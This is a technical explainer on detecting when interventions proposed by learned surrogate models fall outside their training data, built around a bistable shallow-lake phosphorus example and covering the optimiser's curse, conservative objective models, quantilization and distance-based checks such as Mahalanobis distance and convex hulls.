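# Out-of-distribution detection for interventions proposed by learned models

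## When is a proposed intervention out of distribution?

A learned model is fitted to data to predict what a system will do. Out-of-distribution detection checks whether an input to the model resembles that data. Most detection methods were developed for image classifiers. The problem is harder when the input is an intervention, an action that sets some variable of a system from outside, such as the dose of a drug or the amount of phosphorus flowing into a lake. A model returns a prediction for any intervention, and its predictions for interventions nobody has tried look as reliable as the others.

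Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, describe the standard route from data to recommendation. It begins with N records, each pairing an intervention xᵢ with a measure yᵢ of how well it turned out. The modeller takes a flexible function f with adjustable parameters φ and picks the parameters that make the average squared error smallest:

φ* = the φ that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ (f_φ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

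The fitted function now stands in for the real experiment, which makes it a surrogate model. A search then starts from some x and repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises the predicted outcome, with a step size η:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η ∇f(xₜ)

The search runs for a fixed number of steps, and the last x is the proposal. It requires no new experiments along the way, which is useful when an experiment means a clinical trial, but it also means that errors go uncorrected. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) warns that the search itself can end up in regions where the surrogate is unreliable.

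### A lake with two possible states

A shallow lake is a convenient example because a one-line equation captures the difficult part of its behaviour. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026) describes two states that such lakes may be in, each of which tends to sustain itself. In clear water, rooted plants keep algae down and sediment in place. In turbid water, algae block the light that the plants need.

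Nolting and Abbott (2015), in *Balls, cups, and quasi-potentials*, use this equation for the phosphorus concentration n:

dn/dt = c − s·n + r·n^q / (n₀^q + n^q)

Here c is the inflow of phosphorus, s is the rate of loss, and the last term is the phosphorus that the lake recycles internally, which climbs steeply once n passes n₀. With s, r and n₀ all equal to 1, q = 8 and an inflow of 0.53, the lake has two stable states, at n = 0.537 (clear) and n = 1.491 (turbid). An unstable balance point lies between them at 0.971. The lake settles clear if it starts below that point and turbid if it starts above it. Ecologists call the set of starting states that lead to the same stable state its basin of attraction. Solving the equation for other inflows shows that both stable states exist between roughly 0.39 and 0.66. Every lake ends up clear below that range and turbid above it.

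Some real lakes look like this. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues (2007) found in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* that the plants in the Dutch Lake Veluwe vanished when total phosphorus rose above 0.20 mg per litre and came back only when it fell below 0.10. A much fuller ecosystem model, in *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes*, also has both states at phosphorus loads from 1.3 to 3.7 mg per square metre per day. Researchers disagree about how many lakes behave this way.

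Suppose a water authority has records of many lakes that obey the equation exactly. Each record gives a lake's inflow and the concentration at which it settled. The clear lakes have inflows between 0.30 and 0.60, and the turbid ones between 0.50 and 0.80. The authority wants to clear a turbid lake with an inflow of 0.53 by making a modest cut. All the records below 0.50 are of clear lakes, so a model that predicts concentration from inflow alone predicts about 0.45 for an inflow of 0.45, and the search may well propose that cut. The lake would stay turbid, at about 1.38, because it clears only if the inflow drops below 0.39.

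### What can be unfamiliar in a proposal

Taken piece by piece, that proposal contains nothing strange. The records include turbid lakes at 0.53, and they include inflows of 0.45. They do not include a turbid lake with an inflow of 0.45. It helps to keep apart four things that can be new:

- The starting state. A lake at a concentration of 2.5, perhaps after a flood has washed in farm soil, lies above every lake on record, whatever anyone then does to its inflow.
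- The intervention. No lake in the records has an inflow as low as 0.10.
- The combination of the two, as in the authority's proposal.
- The states that follow. Suppose the records did include turbid lakes whose inflow someone had cut to 0.35, but with measurements only before the cut and years afterwards. On its way from 1.49 down to 0.35 the lake passes through every concentration in between. At no constant inflow can a lake rest between about 0.77 and 1.20, so settled lakes supply no data there, and a model that predicts step by step has to cross the gap unaided.

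A check that tests each variable separately would pass the authority's proposal. New combinations are also normal in any system with many variables. Ten variables with ten recorded levels each allow ten billion combinations, and no archive covers more than a small fraction of them.

### Support and the reliable region

The support of the training data is the set of states and interventions for which the data contain examples. It is easily confused with the reliable region, which is the set where the model's error, |f(x) − true outcome|, is at most a stated tolerance ε. Changing the model or the tolerance can change the reliable region but not the support.

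The lake example shows that neither contains the other. In the clear lakes, whose inflows run from 0.30 to 0.60, the recycling term is small, so the concentration nearly equals the inflow. A straight line fitted to these lakes is off by less than 0.02 at an inflow of 0.10, well outside the data. At an inflow of 0.80, which is equally far from the data, the line predicts a concentration of about 0.83, but the lake would settle at 1.79.

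Errors inside the support can be just as bad. At an inflow of 0.53, the authority has many clear lakes and many turbid ones. The prediction that minimises squared error is the average, which is 1.01 for equal numbers of each, but no lake settles at that value. More records of the same kind would only make the estimate of this average more precise, though adding the starting concentration as an input would fix this particular error.

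Extrapolation may work better in real lakes than the equation suggests. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, examined 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States and found no sign of two states. Phosphorus explained 44% of the variance in chlorophyll, a measure of algae, in single-summer data. It explained 83%, along a simple linear relation, in five-year averages from the 99 lakes with long enough records. Part of that rise comes from the selection of lakes, since phosphorus already explained 70% in single-year data from the same 99. If Davidson and colleagues are right, the authority can reasonably extrapolate linearly and expect a modest cut in phosphorus to bring a modest improvement, but the same cut may achieve nothing if lakes like Veluwe are the better guide. Much of the available data can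 fit either prediction.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) measured this mismatch in image recognition. It compared the inputs that a model gets right, which it calls the "model scope", with the training distribution across 54 combinations of network and unfamiliar images. It considered a hypothetical perfect detector that rejects every out-of-distribution image and accepts all others. Even when the unfamiliar images showed objects that the network had no label for, and so could not classify correctly, this detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors occurred on in-distribution images. It did worse with altered or deliberately misleading images. A perfect detector can also reject images that the network labels correctly. Doubling the brightness of the images moved them away from the training data,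 but the network still labelled 80% of them correctly, compared with 94% of the originals. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to aviation. For a system that finds runways, it treats inputs unlike the training data and inputs outside the region where the model works as separate hazards.

Some reports of successful extrapolation should be re-examined, because data that experts consider new may not be out of distribution for the model. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) reports that models often predict well for chemical groups absent from their training data, but that most of those test materials lie within the range the training data cover in the model's representation space.

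### Observing a value and setting it

Even a complete archive of lakes would not directly show what a proposed intervention would do, because records and proposals concern different distributions. Let x be the inflow and y the later concentration. Then p(y | x) is the distribution of y among lakes that happen to have inflow x, while p(y | do(x)) is the distribution of y when someone sets the inflow to x. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-calculus deals with p(y | do(x)). In his diagrams an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, and setting x means deleting every arrow into x and keeping the rest. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) illustrates the difference with a garden sprinkler. A passer-by who notices it running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but the person who has just switched it on can infer neither from the fact that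 it is running.

Suppose that, in the lake example, well-funded districts both cut their phosphorus and removed the fish that eat algae-grazing plankton. Krueger and colleagues list such biomanipulation among the measures that managers combine to restore lakes. Low phosphorus inflow then goes together with clear water partly because the fish are gone. This is confounding, in which a hidden or omitted cause, here the district's budget, affects both the choice of intervention and the outcome. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a small, extreme example in which observing x = 1 makes y = 1 certain, but setting x = 1 does not change the probability of y = 1.

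The usual test of a model, predicting held-out records, does not reveal this error. A model that attributes the effect of the fish to the inflow still scores well, because the held-out lakes come from the same districts as the training lakes, with the same fish policy. *2-Step Agent* (2026) constructs two cases with identical records of a trait and an outcome. The same predictor is perfectly calibrated for both, but the treatment, which the records omit, raises the outcome in one case and lowers it in the other. Resani and Shi (2026), in *DO-JEPA*, found something similar in models that plan actions. In their synthetic test, the model with the lowest prediction error did not represent where in the system an action takes effect.

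Keeping the change small does not give much protection either. According to *From Dependence to Causation* (2016), the observational and interventional distributions can differ by any amount, even under an arbitrarily small intervention. The statistician George Box concluded in 1966 that to learn what happens when you interfere with a system, you have to interfere with it. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) quotes him with approval. His conclusion is a little too strong, since causal assumptions can replace some of the experiments, but someone has to supply those assumptions, and an accuracy figure does not contain them. Ibelings and colleagues had decades of measurements from Lake Veluwe and named the likely drivers of its recovery, but they conceded that field data alone could not formally demonstrate cause and effect.

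Unrecorded variables also complicate the idea of support. An inflow of 0.35 may be common in the archive but new for a district that keeps its fish. If the archive doesn't record whether districts kept their fish, the proposal looks familiar in every recorded variable, and no check can detect that it is out of distribution in the missing one.

### Scores, thresholds and how to grade them

A detector gives each proposal a score, such as its distance to the nearest training example or the spread among several models' predictions, and flags the proposal if the score exceeds a threshold. A false alarm is a flagged proposal whose prediction was good, and a miss is an unflagged proposal whose prediction was bad. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

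Researchers compare detectors without choosing a threshold by plotting the share of bad cases caught against the share of good cases flagged at every possible threshold. The area under this curve, the AUROC, equals the chance that the detector scores a random bad case above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if three bad proposals score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four good ones score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the bad proposal scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible bad-good pairs. The AUROC is therefore 11/12, or about 0.92. A threshold of 0.55 catches two of the bad proposals with no false alarms. Catching the third requires a threshold below 0.4, which also flags the good proposal that scored 0.5.

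AUROC requires a cutoff between good and bad proposals, such as an error of ε, but rank correlation does not. It measures how closely the order of proposals by detector score matches their order by actual error, from −1 for the exact reverse to 1 for a perfect match. For n proposals without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a proposal's rank by score and its rank by error. If a detector orders five proposals correctly except for swapping the worst two, the correlation is 0.9.

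Both measures depend only on how cases are ranked, so a high value does not guarantee a usable alarm. Suppose that 10 proposals in 1,000 are bad, and that a threshold catches 90% of the bad ones while flagging 10% of the good ones. Of the 108 proposals flagged, 99 are good. A detector's measured performance also depends on which cases count as bad. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors and got different results when the task was to spot unfamiliar images than when it was to spot the network's mistakes, which are what matter to someone about to act on a prediction.

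### Odd inputs and chosen proposals

Research on out-of-distribution detection for classifiers mostly tries to determine whether an input came from a distribution other than the training distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many of its methods fail to do even this. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may label an aeroplane as one or the other with full confidence, because the features that separate cats from dogs need not separate either from an aeroplane. However, the network's predictions played no part in selecting the aeroplane as an input.

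A proposed intervention survives a search because the model rates it highly, so the search can favour places where the model errs in the proposal's favour. Damani, Brookes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the training set*, saw this in a protein-design experiment, where a model that had done well on held-out data became steeply less accurate along the search path. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023), in *Is novelty predictable?*, observe that in most uses of machine learning a shift away from the training data happens to the user, whereas a designer causes it on purpose, since a protein better than any on record has to differ from those on record. A detector that rejected every departure from the training data would therefore be correct about novelty but useless for design.

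The answer also arrives later. Anyone can see that the photograph shows an aeroplane, but the authority learns how a lake responds only after changing the inflow, and it may not be able to reverse the effect. If it wrongly flags a cut to 0.35, the water stays turbid for another year. If it lets a clear lake's inflow rise from 0.53 to 0.70 based on the straight line, the lake turns turbid, and returning the inflow to 0.53 does not make the water clear again.

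## Why does searching for the best intervention lead to unreliable predictions?

Suppose the water authority compares 100 restoration plans, each with its own mix of phosphorus cuts, fish removal and replanting. All 100 would work equally well, and the model's prediction for each is off by a random amount that averages zero, so no single prediction is biased. The authority picks the plan with the highest predicted benefit. Because the plans are equally good, this is the plan whose prediction has the largest error in its favour.

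This is called the optimiser's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives the example of three equally good candidates whose errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of the three looks 0.85 better than it is. The same calculation gives about 2.5 for the best-looking of 100 candidates and 3.9 for 10,000. If the authority's predictions are typically off by 10 micrograms of phosphorus per litre, the plan it ranks best out of 100 will look about 25 micrograms per litre better than it is, on average. Real errors are seldom independent, because a model that overrates one plan probably overrates similar plans too. Ten thousand nearly identical plans are therefore equivalent to far fewer independent ones, and the effect is smaller than these figures suggest.

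The overestimate is also smaller when the candidates differ in true quality, although Smith and Winkler (2007), in their correction to the paper, found that it shrinks more slowly than they had first reported. Suppose the true values of the 100 plans also vary with a standard deviation of 1. The winner then has a predicted value about 3.5 above the average plan and a true value about 1.8 above it, so it is a good plan, but its predicted advantage is about twice its true advantage.

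Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that shrinks each prediction towards the average, multiplying its distance from the average by τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ is the spread of the true values and σ is the spread of the errors. Here the factor is one half, and the corrected value of the winner is right on average. The correction can change the ranking only if σ differs between plans. Suppose a familiar plan has a predicted benefit of 2 and σ = 0.5, and an unusual one has a predicted benefit of 3 and σ = 2, with both benefits measured from the average. With τ = 1, the corrected values are 1.6 and 0.6, so the familiar plan wins. However, σ is hard to determine for the unusual plan because there are no records of similar plans from which to measure it. Distance scores and ensemble disagreement are, in effect, attempts to estimate it.

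### How a search collects errors

When prediction errors are typically larger for some plans than for others, the search tends to pick plans with the larger errors. Suppose there are 1,000 equally good plans, of which 990 resemble the records and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, while the other ten are unlike anything on record and have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the best predicted outcome will be one of those ten about 95% of the time.

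The shape of the error distribution matters as well as its width. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the harm from optimising a stand-in for the true goal depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the two, and that long tails can make the optimisation counterproductive. For example, suppose there are 10,000 candidates, and their true values and prediction errors are both normal with a standard deviation of 1. The candidate with the highest prediction then has a true value about 2.7 above average. If ten of the predictions (0.1%) are too high by a further 10, one of those ten will rank first. Its prediction is about 12 above average, but its true value is only about 1.1 above, less than half the earlier gain.

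Offline model-based optimisation generates its candidates as it searches, usually by starting from the best recorded intervention and climbing the surrogate's slope. Each step follows the surrogate's error directly, so a run of 50 steps suffers no less from selection than a comparison of 10,000 plans, even though it visits only 50 points.

To see why, write the surrogate f as the true outcome g plus an error e. The slope of f is then ∇g + ∇e, and a small step of size η along it changes the error by about

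η(∇g·∇e + |∇e|²)

The first term can have either sign, and it averages out if the error is unrelated to the true outcome. The second term is never negative, so the error in the proposal's favour tends to grow with every step. This term sums over all the variables, so a search over 60 variables has many more directions in which to gain from error than a search over two. Where the true outcome levels off, ∇g is close to zero and the search climbs only the error. Squared-error fitting does little to prevent this, since it penalises mistakes only at the records. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, add that valid designs often lie on a thin sheet in a high-dimensional space, so most directions lead off the sheet.

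On Design-Bench, a standard set of test problems, searching for the best design backfires on some tasks but not others. The Ant task is to choose 60 body measurements for a simulated four-legged robot so that it crawls fast. Scores run from 0 for the worst known design to 1 for the best, but the training data exclude the top designs. Tan, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, report that plain gradient ascent started from designs scoring up to 0.565 and ended at 0.273. On a superconductor task, it improved on the best score in the training data, from 0.400 to 0.510.

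An attacker makes adversarial examples by the same procedure, following a classifier's slope to find a slightly altered picture that the network mislabels. But the attacker keeps the alteration small and knows the right label, because the picture still shows the same object. A search for interventions has no such limit on the size of the change, and nobody knows the true outcome of the intervention it finds. Defences against adversarial examples also do not fully carry over to interventions. One defence is to make the network smoother, but Trabucco and colleagues warn that this may be ineffective when the true outcome is not smooth, and a lake near its threshold is such a case.

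### Conservative objective models

Trabucco and colleagues use the search against itself during training. At each training step they take recorded designs, run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current model, and collect the points where the ascent ends. These are the points where the model is most likely to be too optimistic. They then adjust the model to reduce

½ · mean over records of (f(x) − y)² + α · (mean of f over the ascent's endpoints − mean of f over records)

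The first part is ordinary fitting. The second pushes predictions down at the endpoints and up at the records, and α controls how strongly it pushes. Without the upward push, the model would underestimate familiar designs too.

A simplified case makes the effect exact. Let the model set its prediction at each point freely, and treat the endpoints as fixed. If D(x) is the share of records at x and μ(x) the share of endpoints there, the loss is smallest when

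f(x) = y − α(μ(x)/D(x) − 1)

With α = 0.5, the prediction drops by 1 at a point where the search ends three times as often as records occur, and rises by 0.5 at a point where the search never ends. Where D(x) is zero, no record constrains the prediction, and the penalty could lower it without limit. In a real network, only the links between neighbouring predictions prevent this. Trabucco and colleagues therefore adjust α automatically to keep the gap between the two means below a chosen value.

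They also prove that, for a large enough α, the average prediction over the endpoints is no higher than the average true outcome there. This guarantee covers only the average, while the authority will act on a single endpoint. It also applies only to searches no longer than those used in training, which is why the final search also takes 50 steps. Finally, it assumes that the true outcome changes by at most a fixed amount per unit change in the input. The lake violates this assumption because, as the inflow to a turbid lake falls past 0.39, the concentration at which it settles drops abruptly from about 1.2 to about 0.4.

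In the original experiments, the method matched or beat all the methods it was compared with on four of seven tasks. Its normalised average was 0.985, and the next-best method's was 0.852.

### Does the surrogate need accurate values?

Tan and colleagues think that much of this work pursues the wrong goal. To find the best design, a surrogate only needs to rank designs correctly. If its predictions are a strictly increasing function of the true outcome, the design with the highest prediction also has the best true outcome, even if the predicted values are far off.

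To test whether accuracy matters, researchers trained five kinds of surrogate with eight random seeds each and measured each model's squared error on high-scoring designs held out of training. They then compared the ranking by error with the ranking by quality of the final design. If accuracy determined that quality, the rank correlation would have been close to 1, but across five tasks it ranged from −0.57 to 0.24. A measure of ordering, the share of the model's top k designs that are truly among the top k, averaged over all k, had a higher correlation on every task. But its correlations were 0.52, 0.50, 0.26, 0.10 and −0.09, so on three of the five tasks it was also a poor guide to the quality of the final design.

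Their own method draws lists of 1,000 records and trains the surrogate to reproduce the order of each list. The better of its two main versions uses a loss called ListNet, which turns both the true and the predicted scores of a list into probabilities and penalises the mismatch. The two versions had average ranks of 2.2 and 2.7 among 22 methods, and the next best had 5.9. Some of the scores:

| | Ant | D'Kitty (robot) | Superconductor | TF-Bind-8 (DNA) | TF-Bind-10 (DNA) |
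|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best design in the data | 0.565 | 0.884 | 0.400 | 0.439 | 0.467 |
| Plain gradient ascent | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| Ascent on the lowest prediction of an ensemble | 0.282 | 0.884 | 0.514 | 0.979 | 0.632 |
| Conservative objective model | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.460 | 0.953 | 0.644 |
| Ranking model (ListNet) | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.517 | 0.981 | 0.670 |

The ranking loss may not explain all of the full method's improvement. When Tan and colleagues used the same loss in plain gradient ascent and changed little else, the Ant score rose only from 0.273 to 0.280, still far below the best design in the data. Another part of the full method, perhaps the resampling into long lists, must account for most of the improvement on that task.

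The benchmark also allows more attempts than most interventions do. Each method submits 128 designs and receives the score of the best one, so a method could rank first even if its other 127 designs failed. This suits a laboratory that can test 128 DNA sequences, but not an authority that has only one lake to treat. For superconductors, Trabucco and colleagues took the "true" score from a random forest, which is itself a learned model, so a high score there shows that two models agree.

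Someone deciding whether to act often needs more than a correct ranking of the options. The model from the lake example wrongly predicts that a modest cut will clear a turbid lake, but it still ranks the possible cuts correctly, because a lower inflow does mean less phosphorus in the water. If cuts were free, the authority could choose the deepest one and succeed. But cuts cost money, so it wants the smallest one that clears the lake, and to find it, the authority needs accurate predicted values.

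### Quantilization

A different approach, quantilization, limits how strongly the search optimises, on the assumption that the model has errors that cannot be located. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in 2016. The motivating example in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) is a program that maximises stock-market winnings under a goal that omits the harm of a market crash.

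The method needs a base distribution of interventions that people consider acceptable, such as the plans that lake managers have used in the past. It ranks these by predicted value, keeps the top share q, and draws one at random in proportion to its base probability. No intervention can then be more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Multiplying by the cost of each intervention and adding up gives the bound:

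expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

This holds for any cost that is never negative, including costs nobody has thought of, and regardless of where the model is wrong.

Suppose that one past plan in 1,000 ruins a fishery, doing 1,000 units of harm, and that the others do none. The average harm is 1 unit. If the model rates the ruinous plan highest, a search for the maximum will select it and do 1,000 units of harm. Choosing at random from the top tenth of plans (q = 0.1) selects it at most 1% of the time, so the expected harm is at most 10 units. However, this also lowers the predicted benefit. If predictions are normally distributed, the top tenth average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 above. The risk also accumulates over repeated use. If each of fifty separate lakes has a 1% chance of ruin, the chance of at least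 one ruined fishery is 39%.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that quantilization loses its guarantee if the model may underrate interventions without limit as well as overrate them. Only copying the base distribution keeps a guarantee in that case. Carey also tested quantilization on three simulated control tasks with deliberately flawed goals. It did better than full optimisation of the flawed goal on all three, but it clearly beat plain imitation of human players on only one, a hopping robot, and did somewhat worse on the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. These results do not contradict the bound, because Carey's quantilizers learned from samples of human play and only approximated the rule, but they suggest that it may be of modest practical help.

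### Checks inside the search and checks held back

The search can include an out-of-distribution detector by maximising f(x) − λu(x) instead of f(x), where u(x) is the detector's score and λ is the weight of the penalty. Reinforcement learning methods often penalise a model's uncertainty in this way. The search then avoids regions that the detector flags as unfamiliar, and each run ends in a proposal rather than a refusal.

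But the detector's score u has errors too, and the argument about slopes applies to the whole expression, so the search now moves towards places where the prediction is too high and u is too low. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates have predictions so inflated that they outrank all the rest, and the detector catches each of them with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. If the search runs without the detector, the winner is one of the 100, and a check afterwards misses it 5% of the time. If the detector instead removes candidates during the search, about five of the 100 survive, and the winner is one of them. The final proposal is sound only if the detector catches all 100, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so a bad proposal gets through 99.4% of the time.

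The comparison is less one-sided if the errors are moderate, because a penalty that removes most of them will improve the typical proposal. The held-back check also usually leaves the authority with no plan. The authority can discard the flagged plan and search again, but doing this repeatedly makes the detector part of the search again. In the example, the chance of having accepted a bad plan reaches 40% after ten attempts and 90% after 45.

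In *Constrained Offline Black-Box Optimization via Risk Evaluation and Management*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues train a detector to distinguish recorded designs from points found by noisy gradient ascent on the surrogate. The detector's score sets the step size during the search, and where the risk is high the search steps backwards. But those ascent points come from following the surrogate alone, while the final search also responds to the detector, so it can reach points unlike any the detector was trained on. Conservative objective models reduce this mismatch by rerunning the ascent on the updated model throughout training.

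Carey's analysis shows a further weakness of penalties. When there is a continuous range of actions, choosing the one that maximises a weighted sum of predicted value and similarity to past actions puts no limit on how bad the outcome can be. Roughly, a large enough prediction error can outweigh any finite penalty. A hard cutoff on u removes that problem, but the search can still find actions for which u is wrongly below the cutoff.

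A check held back until the end is most useful if it differs from whatever guided the search. A detector that uses the surrogate's internal features may fail on the same designs as the surrogate, even if it played no part in the search. In *Designs from data*, Kumar and Geng (2021) mention one independent test, keeping the best recorded designs out of training and seeing how well the model predicts them. They report that this works reasonably well in practice but doubt that it is the best strategy. It tests whether the model can extrapolate towards better outcomes, but it does so on designs from the archive rather than designs chosen by the search.

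### The cost of caution

Each of these remedies defeats the purpose of the model if applied too strongly. With a very large α, a conservative model rates the recorded designs above all others, so the search returns only those designs. A quantilizer cannot propose anything that has zero probability under its base distribution. Kumar and Geng point out that a method that fails to beat the best recorded design is pointless, since anyone could look that design up.

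The benchmark scores give a rough measure of how much caution can reduce performance. The conservative model did much better than plain ascent on the Ant task, where plain ascent failed badly. But it scored 0.460 on superconductors, compared with 0.510 for plain ascent, and was also slightly behind on both DNA tasks. Caution helped where the surrogate's errors were harmful but lowered scores where they were not, and the user of a new model generally doesn't know which case applies.

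How much caution is sensible depends on whether another experiment will follow. If one will, a common rule in protein engineering adds a multiple of the model's uncertainty to the predicted value, which favors proposals about which little is known. A failed protein then uses one measurement and improves the next model. Offline methods, as Kim and colleagues explain, tend to avoid such uncertain proposals because no later round will correct a mistake. An authority that can first try a plan on a small pond has reason to take more risk than one that must start with its only reservoir.

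Fannjiang and Listgarten treat novelty as a matter of degree. A protein that melts one degree above the highest temperature on record is slightly novel, and they expect learned models to be nearly good enough for such cases already. They call a protein that catalyses a reaction unlike any known one radically novel, and consider this much harder to achieve. How much uncertainty a more ambitious target adds also depends on the problem. In one comparison they cite, designers of fluorescent proteins could aim for much brighter blue with little added uncertainty, but aiming for much brighter red made the predictions far less certain, possibly because the red measurements were noisier.

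Whether a model can predict well beyond its records depends largely on the assumptions about the system built into it. Fannjiang and Listgarten note that in many proteins the effects of single mutations dominate, while interactions between them are sparse. A model built on this assumption can predict the effects of mutations that nobody has combined before. Kumar and Geng give an example with the function −x² − y². If the records contain good values of x and good values of y, but never together, a fitted model can still find the best pair because the two effects add. If only x varies across the records, they contain no information about the effect of y, so no method can improve y. Even records that cover both variables are not enough when the effects do not add, as with the inflow and the starting state of the lake.

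## How is distance from the training data measured, and what does it miss?

A distance score roughly estimates, from the records alone, how wrong the model is likely to be about an unusual plan. Several distance measures are in common use, and they can give conflicting results for the same plan.

### Two points, six measures

Suppose the water authority has recorded the inflows of phosphorus and nitrogen for 1,000 lakes and rescaled both so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The two have a correlation of 0.9, because farmland supplies both. One heavily polluted lake is at (2, 2), so both of its inflows are two standard deviations above average. A plan to cut its nitrogen but leave its phosphorus alone would move it to (2, −2). If the recorded lakes follow a normal distribution, the measures come out roughly as follows:

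| | (2, 2) | (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Range check | inside | inside |
| Straight-line distance from the average lake | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Distance to the nearest record | 0.1 | 2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2.1 | 8.9 |
| Convex hull | inside | outside |
| Probability density | 0.04 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

A range check tests whether each variable lies between its lowest and highest recorded values. With 1,000 normally distributed records, these values are typically about −3.2 and 3.2, so both points pass. But the ellipse that contains 99% of the lakes fills less than a third of the square that the range check accepts.

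The nearest-neighbour distance is the smallest value of ‖x − xᵢ‖ over all records xᵢ. It is large in any empty region, including a gap in the middle of the data. It depends on the variables' units, so users normally rescale the variables first. A single stray record can also make the distance small for every point near it, even if there are no other records nearby. Averaging the distances to several neighbours reduces this problem, and the software described in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) also counts how many training points lie within a threshold distance.

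The Mahalanobis distance takes correlations into account. With μ for the average record and Σ for the covariance matrix, which holds the variances and covariances of the variables, it is

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

For two variables with unit variance and correlation ρ, this becomes

d² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

At (2, 2) that gives (4 − 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 4.2, so d is 2.1. At (2, −2) it gives (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 80, so d is 8.9. About 12% of the lakes are farther out than the first point, and almost none are farther out than the second.

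Mahalanobis distance treats the data as one elliptical cloud, which describes a system with two states poorly. Among lakes with an inflow of 0.53, half of them clear and half turbid, the average concentration of 1.01 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero. It therefore counts as the most typical value possible, although no lake settles there. Its nearest-neighbour distance is about 0.48, the largest possible for any value between the two states.

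A density estimate measures how thickly the records lie around a point. A common version places a small bump K, with a total area of 1, on each of the N records and averages them:

p(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ K(x − xᵢ)

If the training data follow a single normal distribution, the density at a point is proportional to exp(−d²/2), where d is the point's Mahalanobis distance from the mean. Ranking points from highest to lowest density is therefore the same as ranking them from smallest to largest Mahalanobis distance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (Diers and Pigorsch, 2022) describes the nearest-neighbour distance as an indirect density estimate, because large distances to neighbours correspond to low density.

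### The convex hull

The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the records xᵢ. A point x is inside it if Σλᵢxᵢ = x for some nonnegative weights λᵢ that add up to 1. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the data.

King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, made this test practical for data with many variables. Constructing the hull is infeasible for such data because the number of faces can grow as n^(k/2) for n records and k variables. King and Zeng instead search for the weights directly using linear programming, which takes a computer seconds.

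They applied the test to the effect of democracy, a standard question in political science. Their data covered 5,814 country-years, and they considered what would have happened if every autocracy had been a full democracy and every full democracy an autocracy. Only 28.4% of these hypothetical cases were inside the hull. Poland becoming an autocracy in 1990 was inside it, but Canada becoming one in 1996 was not, because no recorded autocracy was enough like Canada in other respects.

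King and Zeng also prove a result about why distance matters. Suppose two models, g₁ and g₂, give about the same prediction at a central point x* of the data, and their slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂. Then

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) · ‖x − x*‖

So the limit on how much two equally well-fitting models can disagree rises as x moves away from the data. The models may still agree far from the data, and both may be wrong when they do. Like the guarantee for conservative models, the proof does not cover sudden jumps such as the lake's.

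The hull does detect the bad proposal from the first lake example, in which the authority cuts a turbid lake's inflow from 0.53 to 0.45. At an inflow of 0.45, the hull of the recorded pairs reaches a concentration of only about 1.16, and the turbid lake starts at 1.49. But the hull does not detect gaps in its interior, such as the one at the midpoint between the clear and turbid lakes. King and Zeng therefore recommend using a distance measure as well. They use Gower's, which divides the difference in each variable by that variable's range and averages the results. About a quarter of their records were within 0.1 of a hypothetical democratic Hungary in 1989, and almost none were that close to a democratic Saudi Arabia in 1996.

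People chose these cases, but Zhu and Burer (2024), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, tested the hull on points chosen by a search. They took seven known functions with two to ten inputs, fitted models to noisy samples, and ran 37,800 searches for the models' lowest predictions. They repeated each search inside different regions and compared the prediction at the chosen point with the true value. Restricting the search to the hull instead of the range box multiplied the median error by 0.42 to 1.03, depending on the function and the sampling. An isolation forest, which flags points that a few random cuts separate from the rest, gave factors from 0.16 to 1.47. Both checks usually reduced the error, but on some functions they made no difference or increased it.

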